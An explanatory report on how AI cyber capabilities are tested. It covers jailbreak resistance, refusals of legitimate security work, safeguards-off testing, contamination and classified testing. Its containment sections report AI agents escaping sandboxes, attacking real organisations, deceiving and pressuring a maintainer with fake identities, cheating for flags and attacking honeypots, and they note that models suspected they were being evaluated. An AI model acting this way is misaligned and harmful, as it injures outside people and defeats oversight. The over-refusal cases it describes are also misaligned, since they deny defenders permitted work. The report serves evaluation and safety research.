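Sonnet 4.5 refused all requests involving the harmless sites and none involving the real ones, the reverse of what the framework requires. The requests seem to have been worded differently in the two tests, which may explain part of the reversal, but a model that checked its targets should have done better in both. Across all eight models, agents examined the site and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs on the real websites. Stronger models have since replaced most of the eight, so the results are better evidence of a weakness in the refusal method than of how current products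 behave.

Readers need the last column to interpret the utility score, because a skilled model that never refuses gets the highest possible utility. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini 3.1 Pro leads because of a general willingness to attack rather than better judgement.

The framework also has a problem that better measurement can't solve. An agent can't reliably confirm that a user has permission to test a system, and documents can be forged. An agent that refuses all healthcare targets also refuses a hospital's own security staff. Jones and colleagues present their categories as a starting point and want policymakers and security professionals to help refine them.

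### Resistance to jailbreaks

Instead of asking openly, a person with harmful aims may use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Resistance is the share of jailbreak attempts that fail to get harmful help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (95% interval 88–94%), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (54–64%). The intervals don't overlap, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

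The choice of prompts may explain some of the gap between Sol's and Astra's scores. OpenAI used other models to generate prompts that would defeat its earlier models, so Sol's low score is partly a result of how OpenAI built the test. Astra's training had also included attacks from some of the same prompt-writing models. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise those attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used to produce training data. That makes Astra's 91.5% more credible, but the score covers only a fixed list of prompts, and a new kind of attack might succeed more often.

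The figure also applies to single prompts, while a real attacker can keep trying. If each prompt has an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tries ten has about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI tested this separately with an automated attacker that adapts to the model's replies over several turns. The model fails if it gives unsafe help in any attempt, just as a model passes a task under pass@k if any of its k attempts succeeds.

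In another respect, the 91.5% makes the product look weaker than it is. OpenAI tested only the model's trained refusals, but an attacker would also have to get past the filters that monitor conversations in the released product. It is hard to say how much protection the filters add, because prompts that get past the refusals may be unusually likely to get past the filters too, or unusually easy for the filters to detect.

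The figure also doesn't measure how much harm the other 8.5% could do. A model can answer a forbidden question badly, and a jailbreak may make the model less capable. OpenAI therefore has outside testers check whether a jailbroken model can still perform the relevant tasks. For cyber tasks, they use ExploitBench. Four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. The search had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, an advantage over the firms and real attackers. The firms' failure to find a serious jailbreak is therefore only moderately reassuring.

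A model could score 100% on this test by refusing everything, so interpreting the 91.5% also requires measuring how often the same model wrongly refuses security work.

### Legitimate work that models refuse

When Dahiya and colleagues tested their own web applications, GPT-5.4 wrongly refused in two or three of every five runs. It stopped partway through so often that they left it out of the full runs of their structured testing procedure. The results therefore contain no score for GPT-5.4, which makes the refusals harder to notice than a score of zero would. Five runs are too few for a precise rate, since three refusals in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. The researchers also sell a model that they promote as willing to do this work.

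OpenAI's figures suggest that refusals depend heavily on the type of task. *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better than its predecessor at avoiding unnecessary refusals of harmless requests in general. But on one defensive task, creating a proof-of-concept exploit to confirm that a flaw is real, Astra with ordinary access completed 2.4% of requests, down from 5% for Sol. OpenAI had warned before the launch that the safeguards would cause more friction for legitimate users than it ultimately wanted.

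This also limits what the log investigations can show. Sol refused in none of its 93 attempts, which is encouraging for analysts tracing an intrusion that has already happened. But it may still refuse to help a maintainer prove that a flaw is exploitable, which looks much more like an attack.

### Vetted users and versions of one model

Some developers relax the safeguards for users they have vetted, to reduce wrongful refusals without helping criminals. OpenAI calls its programme Trusted Access for Cyber. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity. Accepted users get a setting called Daybreak Blue, which permits more security work but keeps monitoring in place. The table shows the share of requests that each model completed with and without Daybreak Blue.

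| Task | Sol, ordinary access | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, ordinary access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks for a defender | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, both models also completed all requests to find, analyse and patch vulnerabilities. OpenAI found that Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of more advanced cyber requests, even with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI considers this a success because the setting isn't meant to permit everything.

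OpenAI also gives accounts it considers high risk a stricter setting that blocks most of the ambiguous work ordinary users can get. A small group of testers had early access to Astra for advanced security work, and evaluators may receive a version with safeguards removed. "Astra" in a table of results can therefore mean at least four configurations, and a score is hard to interpret unless the tester states which one was used. The capability results in *Path to Astra*, for example, come from Daybreak Blue, so a customer with an ordinary account shouldn't expect to reproduce them.

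The later Cybench runs raise the same issue. Kassianik and colleagues had passed only the first tier of OpenAI's verification, which doesn't give access to its specialised cyber model. The technical logs didn't record the change in the account's status, so the researchers had to report it themselves. Another team whose account had a different status could use the same model name, scaffold and spending cap and get a very different score.

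### Testing with safeguards off

Testers who want to measure ability need a way round refusals, and usually rely on the developer to provide one. The developer can switch off the filters that surround the model, supply a version trained not to refuse (often called "helpful-only"), or do both. Switching off only the filters leaves the trained refusals in place, so a model tested "without safeguards" may still decline tasks.

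A helpful-only version can also differ from the released model in ways other than refusals. On one OpenAI test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the standard version scored 0.40. Removing refusals therefore doesn't always raise a score. OpenAI reported the higher figure, which makes sense for a test meant to find the most a model can do.

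Few testers get this access. Developers give it to government bodies such as AISI, which used it for Zero Energy, and to some specialist organisations. They have good reason to be selective, because criminals would want a capable model without safeguards. Most university researchers can therefore test only the public product, so their results reflect both what a model can do and what its developer permits. They also can't easily check the ability scores that developers and governments publish.

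This makes comparisons between closed and open-weight models especially awkward. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes how US and UK agencies jointly evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 didn't run its own code in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. The agencies tested the closed US models with their outer safeguards disabled. They also found that Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits.

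This is a fair comparison of ability. But an ordinary user can get everything Kimi K3 showed in the test, and normally can't get what the closed models showed. The gap in what the models offer that user is therefore smaller than the gap in ability, and a strong closed product might even give less help with an attack than Kimi K3.

### Why report both conditions

A score with safeguards off is the relevant one for a government that wants to know how dangerous a stolen model would be, since the outer filters run on the developer's computers and wouldn't come with it. It also gives early warning of what open-weight models may be able to do some months later. A score with safeguards on is more useful to a company choosing a tool for its security team, provided the tester had the same kind of account the team will have.

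To measure how much the safeguards achieve, a tester has to compare scores with safeguards on and off, using the same tasks, scaffold and budget. Suppose an agent breaks into the lending-library website in 60% of attempts with safeguards off and 3% with them on. The safeguards have then stopped most attacks by people who ask openly. If it succeeds 3% of the time in both conditions, the score is low because the model is bad at the task, not because of the safeguards.

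A determined attacker will probably get results somewhere between the two scores. Jailbreak tests help show where. They are most informative when testers measure whether the attack succeeds, not just whether the model agrees to help.

Scores with safeguards on are worth reporting alongside scores with them off, because people use the released product. The main objection is that scores with safeguards on go out of date quickly. A developer can adjust a filter overnight without changing the model's name, and the next tester may get a different result. This is a reason to publish the date, the type of account and the number of refusals with these scores.

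### Removing skills during training

Refusals and filters leave a model's ability intact. A developer can also try to prevent the model from acquiring the ability. This matters most for open-weight models, because users can alter them and nobody can recall them after release. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Maier (2026), the company removed security-related data from the general text and code used partway through training and from the tasks used in later reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. It kept the ordinary coding tasks.

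Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained with the removed data included, a comparison few developers have made public. Both had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and had three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the version with the data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, and a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7%.

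These four percentages match scores of 19, 17, 7 and 18 tasks out of 21. If the test had only 21 tasks, removing the data lowered the model's score by two tasks, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time. A test with 42 or 63 tasks would also fit the percentages and make the evidence somewhat stronger. The benchmark is private, so outsiders can't check how many tasks it has.

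Allowing three attempts per task may also hide part of the effect. A model that used to solve a task every time and now solves it one time in three can still get full credit. Success rates for single attempts would show whether the released model had become less reliable.

Even if the whole drop is real, it is small compared with the rise from 33.3% to 81%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training of the later kind, so general training seems to have added far more hacking skill than the removal took away. This is plausible because finding a flaw requires much the same understanding of code as fixing one. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai, by contrast, deliberately added training that rewarded its model for finding security flaws. Z.ai then delayed releasing the weights because the model had become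 so good at exploiting those flaws.

Moonshot justifies releasing K3.1 Pro on the grounds that it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, so the release doesn't extend what the most capable models can do. But closed models come with filters and account checks that a downloaded model lacks, so the release could still increase what an unvetted person can do. Removing the data also limits defenders. A developer can lift a refusal for a vetted hospital security team, but a skill the model never learned is missing for everyone unless someone trains the model further. Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much training that would take.

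## Containment and the agent's conduct during a test

Switching off a model's safeguards for a test also removes some of the protection for people outside the test, so testers rely more on containment, the technical limits that keep an agent inside its test environment. The most obvious limit is to disconnect the environment from the internet. But real attackers use the internet to download tools, read documentation and learn about their targets, so an agent without it may score lower than it would if an attacker were using it. An agent with open access can reach people who, unlike volunteers in an uplift trial, have no chance to give or withdraw consent, such as the owner of a website it happens to find.

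### AISI's July 2026 incident

AISI chose open access in July 2026, when it compared a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

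Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. These counts are a little misleading because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models stayed in scope in all 44 of their combined runs. Even the per-run rates are hard to compare because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts for others to use, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that Sol reused a login token that another company's agent had left exposed.

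AISI names several conditions that contributed. It had deliberately opened the internet connection and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to leave the intended scope to solve the task. The prompt set a scope but didn't explain what the agents could use the internet for or forbid them to deceive people. These conditions don't fully explain the behavior, since in some runs the agent acted this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

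The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the runs live. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

AISI's investigation found no evidence of real-world harm, which is weaker than showing there was none. Some actions had limited effects outside the test, and AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student in Texas warned the maintainer about the code, and that the agent then used a false account to discredit the student. A count of successful attacks would omit this incident, even though two people outside the test had to deal with the agent.

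### What the agents believed

An agent that mistakes a real maintainer for a character in the exercise makes a different error from one that knowingly attacks a real person. In August, AISI couldn't say which had happened. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by running the model in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. This was true in the copies, so its reasons matter more than its conclusion, and the researchers judged those reasons invalid.

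The researchers also found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A mistaken belief therefore can't account for all of its behaviour. Other companies' models gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic also judged the behaviour severe.

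Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, puts more weight on the testers' choices. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again*. The two views are compatible, because AISI's set-up made the attacks possible, but most runs under the same kind of set-up stayed in scope.

### How a faulty task changes the score

A misconfigured prompt can distort the success rate as well as the agent's conduct. Suppose a tester runs the lending-library task 100 times, and 30 of the prompts wrongly imply that no permitted route to the flag exists. In the other 70 runs, the agent succeeds 42 times, or 60%. If it respects the limits and gives up in the 30 faulty runs, the tester reports 42%, which understates its ability. An equally skilled agent that ignores the limits might also find the flag in 10 of the faulty runs and score 52%,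 ten points higher only because it ignored the limits.

Dropping all 30 faulty runs would fix this, and both agents would score 60%. Dropping only the runs in which an agent misbehaved is riskier, because those runs are often on the hardest tasks. When METR (2026) discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts on software work, it had no data left for several long tasks. It estimated Sol's time horizon at 71 hours, with a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and didn't consider the estimate robust.

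Faulty containment can make an agent look worse behaved than it is. Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The fictional target in one puzzle shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real one, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (Kelley, 2026) describes another accidental connection, through which three Claude models reached outside systems. To judge conduct in such cases, a tester needs to know what the agent attacked, what it had been told, and what it could have noticed.

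### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark. The test was meant to be offline, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents could still use an internal server that supplied software packages and had limited internet access. The agents used this server to exchange messages and get out of the test environment. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of answers. An unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part.

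Tasks that looked impossible seem to have been a major cause. Before the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those using the most reasoning produced most of the activity. A generous budget also gives an agent more time to look for unintended routes.

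The agents' beliefs about scoring also prolonged the intrusion. Most agents had already got the right flag by cheating, but some had read online that ExploitGym also checks whether an exploit uses the intended vulnerability. This news spread on the message board, so many kept attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the extra days of intrusion didn't raise the agents' scores.

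Communication between agents also undermines the scores. A success rate counts each attempt as one agent's work. If a hundred agents share their discoveries, their attempts are closer to one very large attempt by a team, and neither pass@1 nor pass@k has its usual meaning.

### Tighter controls

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its own incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume. AISI had tightened its limits on internet access, which staff now have to justify for each test instead of allowing by default. It had also introduced real-time monitoring of runs and changed how it designs tests and their environments. AISI had also promised extra checks that every task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route, which should improve both the scores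 and the agents' conduct.

OpenAI responded with more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power for monitoring agents' reasoning.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents had different causes but shared one failure, a lack of monitoring. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests by accident, and AISI had opened the connection on purpose. Live monitoring would probably have shortened all these incidents. But it can't replace containment, because an alert may come after an agent has already sent a harmful message.

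AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This gets harder as models improve. On OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded against one of 22 targets, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded against 10, including one of three programs that control outgoing network traffic. An environment that contained Sol may therefore fail to contain Astra, and testers can't assume a test is offline just because they have disconnected it.

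### Adherence to scope

Adherence to scope is the share of attempts in which an agent stays within the limits the tester sets. It is a separate measure from success, because an agent can complete a task while breaking those limits or fail while staying within them.

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded within scope | 45 | 50 |
| Succeeded by going out of scope | 20 | 0 |
| Failed within scope | 25 | 50 |
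| Failed after going out of scope | 10 | 0 |
| **Success rate** | 65% | 50% |
| **Adherence to scope** | 70% | 100% |

B solved more of the task as set, so a company that wants an agent to test its own network should prefer B, even though A has the higher overall success rate. Someone estimating what criminals could do has more reason to care about A's 20 successes outside the scope, since criminals don't keep to one.

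Attempted violations should count against an agent even if they fail. The agent that submitted the code in July still attempted one, even though the maintainer chose to refuse it. Testers also have to decide how serious an action must be to count, and whether to count ten actions in one run as one violation or ten.

An agent that has no way to leave its scope will always adhere to it perfectly. When containment is good, testers can therefore measure adherence only if they build an opportunity to leave the scope into the sandbox.

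### OpenAI's honeypot test

OpenAI planted such an opportunity in a test it developed after the Hugging Face incident. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and put a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the agent had no permission to attack. Reaching this flag takes about as much work as one of ExploitGym's easier tasks, so the flag offers a stuck agent a shortcut.

OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the honeypot in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. The system card gives Sol's rate as 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI later ran a slightly updated version of the test, in which Sol attacked the honeypot in 59.6% of runs and succeeded in 53.0%.

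| Model (updated test) | Attacked the honeypot | Attack succeeded | Solved the assigned task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 53.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 9.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |

A grader that accepted either flag would score Sol at about 53% and Astra at 1.3%, even though Astra solved more of the assigned tasks and never attacked the honeypot.

Luna's rate may be lower than Sol's because Luna is worse at spotting and following the shortcut, not because it is better behaved. Half of Luna's attacks failed, compared with about one in nine of Sol's. OpenAI also chose tasks that models almost never solve, so the 56% figure is not an estimate of how often Sol goes out of scope in general.

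### What zero violations can establish

Finding no violations leaves the same kind of uncertainty as finding no successes. A result of zero violations in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. Even a small rate matters when a tester does many runs. If an agent went out of scope in 1% of runs, an exercise of 122 runs, like AISI's, would have a 71% chance of including at least one violation.

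Repeating a test can't show what a model would do in a different situation. OpenAI acknowledges that its honeypot test covers only two planted services in unusually hard puzzles. AISI ran a test closer to its own incident, giving Astra difficult cyber tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, with other models simulating all the systems and people. Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.05% to 1.4%) when they explicitly prohibited using it. Because some runs still went out of scope despite clear instructions, such instructions can't replace containment.

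The two tests also gave opposite results on whether Astra is an improvement. In AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than previous OpenAI models, but in the honeypot test it attacked in none of its runs, while Sol attacked in more than half. A claim that one model stays within scope better than another therefore needs to specify what opportunity the models had to go outside it.

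A model may also act differently because it suspects a test. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. The 12% overstates the danger if Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that no real people are involved, and a rate of zero on a honeypot understates the danger if the model held back because it suspected a trap. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about half of samples at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

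### What offline tests still measure

An offline test can't show how well an agent finds current tools, looks up newly published flaws or gathers information about an organisation. It also can't show whether an agent could deceive a real employee, and after July no tester should try to find that out on strangers. Simulated people and services can fill part of this gap. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe tests of fraud and data leaks in which they simulated every tool, accepting some loss of realism to avoid unexpected real-world effects. However, an agent that recognises the simulation may not behave as it would outside it.

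Working offline affects tests of other skills much less. To write an exploit for a supplied program, move through a network, repair code or investigate logs, an agent mainly needs material that the tester can put inside the sandbox. Being offline can even improve the measurement, because the agent can't look up a published solution. Testers can also install common tools in advance, but the score then partly reflects which tools they chose.

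Offline successes are easier to interpret than offline failures. The Astra models took over Zero Energy without internet access, so they didn't need it for that network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt under the same restriction, but it is unclear whether the model lacked the skill or only a tool that an attacker could have downloaded.

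## Public tests, private tests and withheld findings

Cutting off internet access stops an agent from looking up a published solution during a test, but the solution may already be in the model's training data. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping their tasks private, but this makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

Anyone can rerun a public test, dispute its grading and fix its mistakes. When OpenAI improved the faulty public grader for SEC-bench Pro, it reported the change to the benchmark's maintainer so that others could adopt it. But developers can also train for a public test. Axios reported that agents given additional training and human expertise beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Attackers could use the same tasks to improve their own agents.

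Private tests have mistakes too, and usually only their owners can find them. OpenAI retired a private biology test partly because some unfinished versions of its models had inferred that each question had a single right answer from the name of a software setting, which included "single_true". OpenAI discovered the problem by reading transcripts that outsiders couldn't see.

### Detecting contamination

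Contamination includes both answers a model memorised in training and answers it finds during a test. The model may have memorised the exact flag, or only the general method someone used to exploit a vulnerability. Generating a new flag for each run makes a memorised flag useless, but the model can still use a memorised method.

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so they look for signs of contamination in its answers. Kassianik and colleagues recommend checking for it by removing the evidence, changing the question, asking the model for an answer before its first search, and using private tasks or recent incidents.

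Testers can check whether a model has memorized the answer to a published exercise by changing the answer and running the exercise again. For example, if the task is to find which IP address downloaded a library's membership list, they can change that address in the logs. A model that still gives the old address has probably memorized the published answer. Giving the new address doesn't rule out contamination (the exercise having been in the training data), because the model may have memorized where to look.

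### Boss of the SOC without the logs

Kassianik and colleagues filtered out published solutions in their main runs of Boss of the SOC, the log-investigation competition, but this couldn't remove anything the models had learned in training. So they also asked the models the questions without logs, web search or other tools. In one version the models saw only the question, and in the other they also saw the answers to earlier questions, as they had in the main runs.

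| Model | Question only | With earlier answers | With earlier answers and tools | Percentage points added by tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% | 19.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% | 52.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% | 64.8 |

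Given only the question, without the logs, three of the six models got about half the points and the other three scored less than 20%. Memory is the most likely reason for the higher scores, because all six models should have done well if the questions were easy to guess. Kassianik and colleagues are more cautious, calling the pattern consistent with contamination but not proof of how it happened. Some models may also be more willing to guess than others. The gain from earlier answers is harder to interpret, because an earlier answer could help a model either recall the next one or work it out by reasoning.

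Fable 5's 88.4% is better evidence of investigative skill than Sol's 91.4%, because Fable 5 needed the tools for most of its points. Sol may still be as good at investigating, since it might have been able to find in the logs the answers it could give without them. Subtracting the score without tools would therefore not measure its skill fairly. The researchers also ran each version without tools only once, so small differences between models mean little.

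### Astra's 100% on ExploitBench

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench, according to Anthropic. Epoch AI notes that all the software flaws it tests already have patches. The agent receives the patch as part of the task, so knowing the patch isn't contamination, but remembering someone else's exploit would be.

OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated Astra's 100% score, so it built an internal version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. OpenAI published the first scores at launch, then reported a lower score for Astra in an appendix it added to the system card later in September.

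| | Public ExploitBench | Internal version |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 | 20, disclosed June to August 2026 |
| Target | A browser's JavaScript engine | The engine and official Chrome releases |
| Scoring | Partial credit, pooled over five attempts | Rate of running the model's own code |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% at launch, 31.5% in the appendix |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits |

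The appendix also gives a score for GPT-6 Sol, a different model from GPT-5.6 Sol, and both scored 5.5%. Astra's two scores may come from different runs or settings. Either way, Astra did far worse on the new flaws than on the old ones.

Much of that drop could come from the scoring. A score of 39.0% on 20 flaws is 7.8 flaws, so the score must be an average over repeated attempts. If Astra had an independent 39% chance of exploiting each flaw on each attempt, it would exploit about 92% of them at least once in five attempts. If it kept succeeding on the same few flaws, extra attempts would help much less.

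The tasks may also be harder. The internal version includes official browser releases, and OpenAI warns that some of the flaws may not allow an attacker to run code under the test's conditions, so the maximum possible score may be below 100%. A cleaner check for contamination would compare results on equally difficult flaws from before and after the cutoff, using the same scoring.

Contamination is an even weaker explanation for Astra's lead over Sol. The lead grew on the new flaws, when it should have shrunk if it came mainly from memory. Astra scored 1.3 times as high as Sol on the public version and 2.7 times as high on the internal one, even comparing Astra's lower internal score with Sol's higher one. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the internal test, which it couldn't have learned about from published reports.

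### Why tests on current products age

OpenAI's internal version will also become less useful. Although its tasks are private, the flaws are now public, so later models may learn about them in training.

Tests that require a model to find new flaws in current products are also hard to repeat under the same conditions. Suppose a model finds a zero-day in a database in June, the maintainers patch it in July, and a tester wants to try a newer model in September. The task is probably harder on the latest version of the database because there is one fewer flaw to find. The June version still has the flaw, but the newer model's training data may describe it, so the task may test whether the model can exploit a known flaw rather than discover a new one.

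In FrontierCyber, Irregular includes tasks on current and older versions of products and labels the two kinds separately. Its comparisons use a snapshot, a dated record of the tasks, software, settings and scoring. The runs being compared must also take place at the same time, because new techniques can make the tasks easier even when the snapshot hasn't changed.

The same-time rule matters most when one model has newer training data or can search the web. It matters less for an unchanged model working offline on unchanged software, which should do about equally well in June and September. The rule also makes tracking progress more work, because the tester has to rerun the older model each time a new one appears.

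### What responsible disclosure leaves out

Under responsible disclosure, people who find a flaw report it privately to the maintainers and withhold the details until the maintainers have had time to fix it. This protects the product's users, but it also means readers lack information they need to judge the finding.

OpenAI had Astra attack a browser and an operating system in a laboratory, while experts supervised without giving it ideas. OpenAI withheld the products' names, their detailed configurations and how the exploits worked, so readers can't check how well protected the targets were.

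The configuration mattered in the browser test. Astra's first successful exploit took 29 hours, but experts then found that the test version lacked some of the released product's protections, which readers know only because OpenAI reported it. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release.

OpenAI also withheld the names of the affected software in Sandbox Bench, where all but one of the flaws are zero-days. Irregular described Astra's zero-days only in general terms, because some may still be present in products people use. One, in a widely used open-source database, could have let an attacker run commands on the server. Readers can see why this flaw would be serious, but they can't tell whether the database was unusually easy to attack.

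Not every missing detail protects users, though. Irregular didn't say how many Elite challenges FrontierCyber has, although the number wouldn't help an attacker. OpenAI's system card gives it as seven. Astra failed all seven, but this is only weak evidence of a limit, because the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 41%.

### The classified US tests

Classified tests give the public even less to check. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set the August deadline for the classified benchmarking process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a US spy agency, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Agencies may share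 their assessments with developers and researchers, but the order doesn't require them to publish anything.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the framework was complete by its deadline. The order treats the voluntary framework and the classified benchmark as separate tasks, so the official's statement doesn't show how far the tests had progressed. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that later in August the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Without the tasks, the threshold and the results, outsiders can't judge whether the programme measures the right abilities.

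Classified tasks are less likely to end up in training data, and they can use flaws that would be dangerous to publish. But Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that an opaque process undermines public trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its errors.

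The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. They could find a broken grader without revealing the tasks, though the extra review would take time. They wouldn't be fully independent, because they work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. The public would still have to trust their conclusions.

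### Partial remedies

One compromise is to publish the method but not the tasks. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains how the company studies real attacks, works out what decisions the attackers faced, and builds new environments that pose similar problems. Readers can judge whether the method is sensible, but because Irregular keeps the finished scenarios private, they can't tell whether a particular one is faulty or impossible.

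With an outside tester, the developer isn't the only judge of its own model. Readers still have to trust the tester, which may have reasons to stay on good terms with the developer. Irregular, for example, works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic and needs their cooperation to test models before release.

Institutions running a joint test can check each other's work, but they may all rely on the same flawed benchmark. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a British and American test that used ExploitBench, a public benchmark whose vulnerabilities models may have seen in training. Such contamination normally raises scores, so it can't explain Kimi K3's failures, but it could have exaggerated the gap between Kimi K3 and the stronger models if those models remembered more about the vulnerabilities.

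Delayed publication lets outsiders check the evidence later. A tester can publish old tasks after replacing them, and a developer can name the affected products once users have installed the fixes. But the details may come out too late to affect the decision to release the model, and the published tasks can no longer serve as unseen tests.

Testers can also publish a random half of their tasks and keep the other half private. Outsiders can then look for faults in the published half. With enough tasks, random selection should make the two halves about equally hard. If later models do much better on the published half under the same scoring rules and budget, contamination is the likely reason.

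## From test scores to claims about risk

A test can be uncontaminated, fairly graded and open to inspection, and still measure only what a model did on a set of tasks. To conclude that the model makes cyberattacks more harmful, a developer or government needs further premises, which test reports often leave unstated. The usual argument runs:

1. The tasks resemble real attacks.
2. The score shows the best the model can do.
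3. Attackers can get that ability and use it.
4. Defenders don't offset it.
5. Therefore, cyberattacks will do more harm.

### Testing the premises

Tests on real products give the best evidence that tasks resemble attacks. When a model finds a zero-day in a database that companies run today, the flaw is clearly realistic. But finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) found that testers had concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping access.

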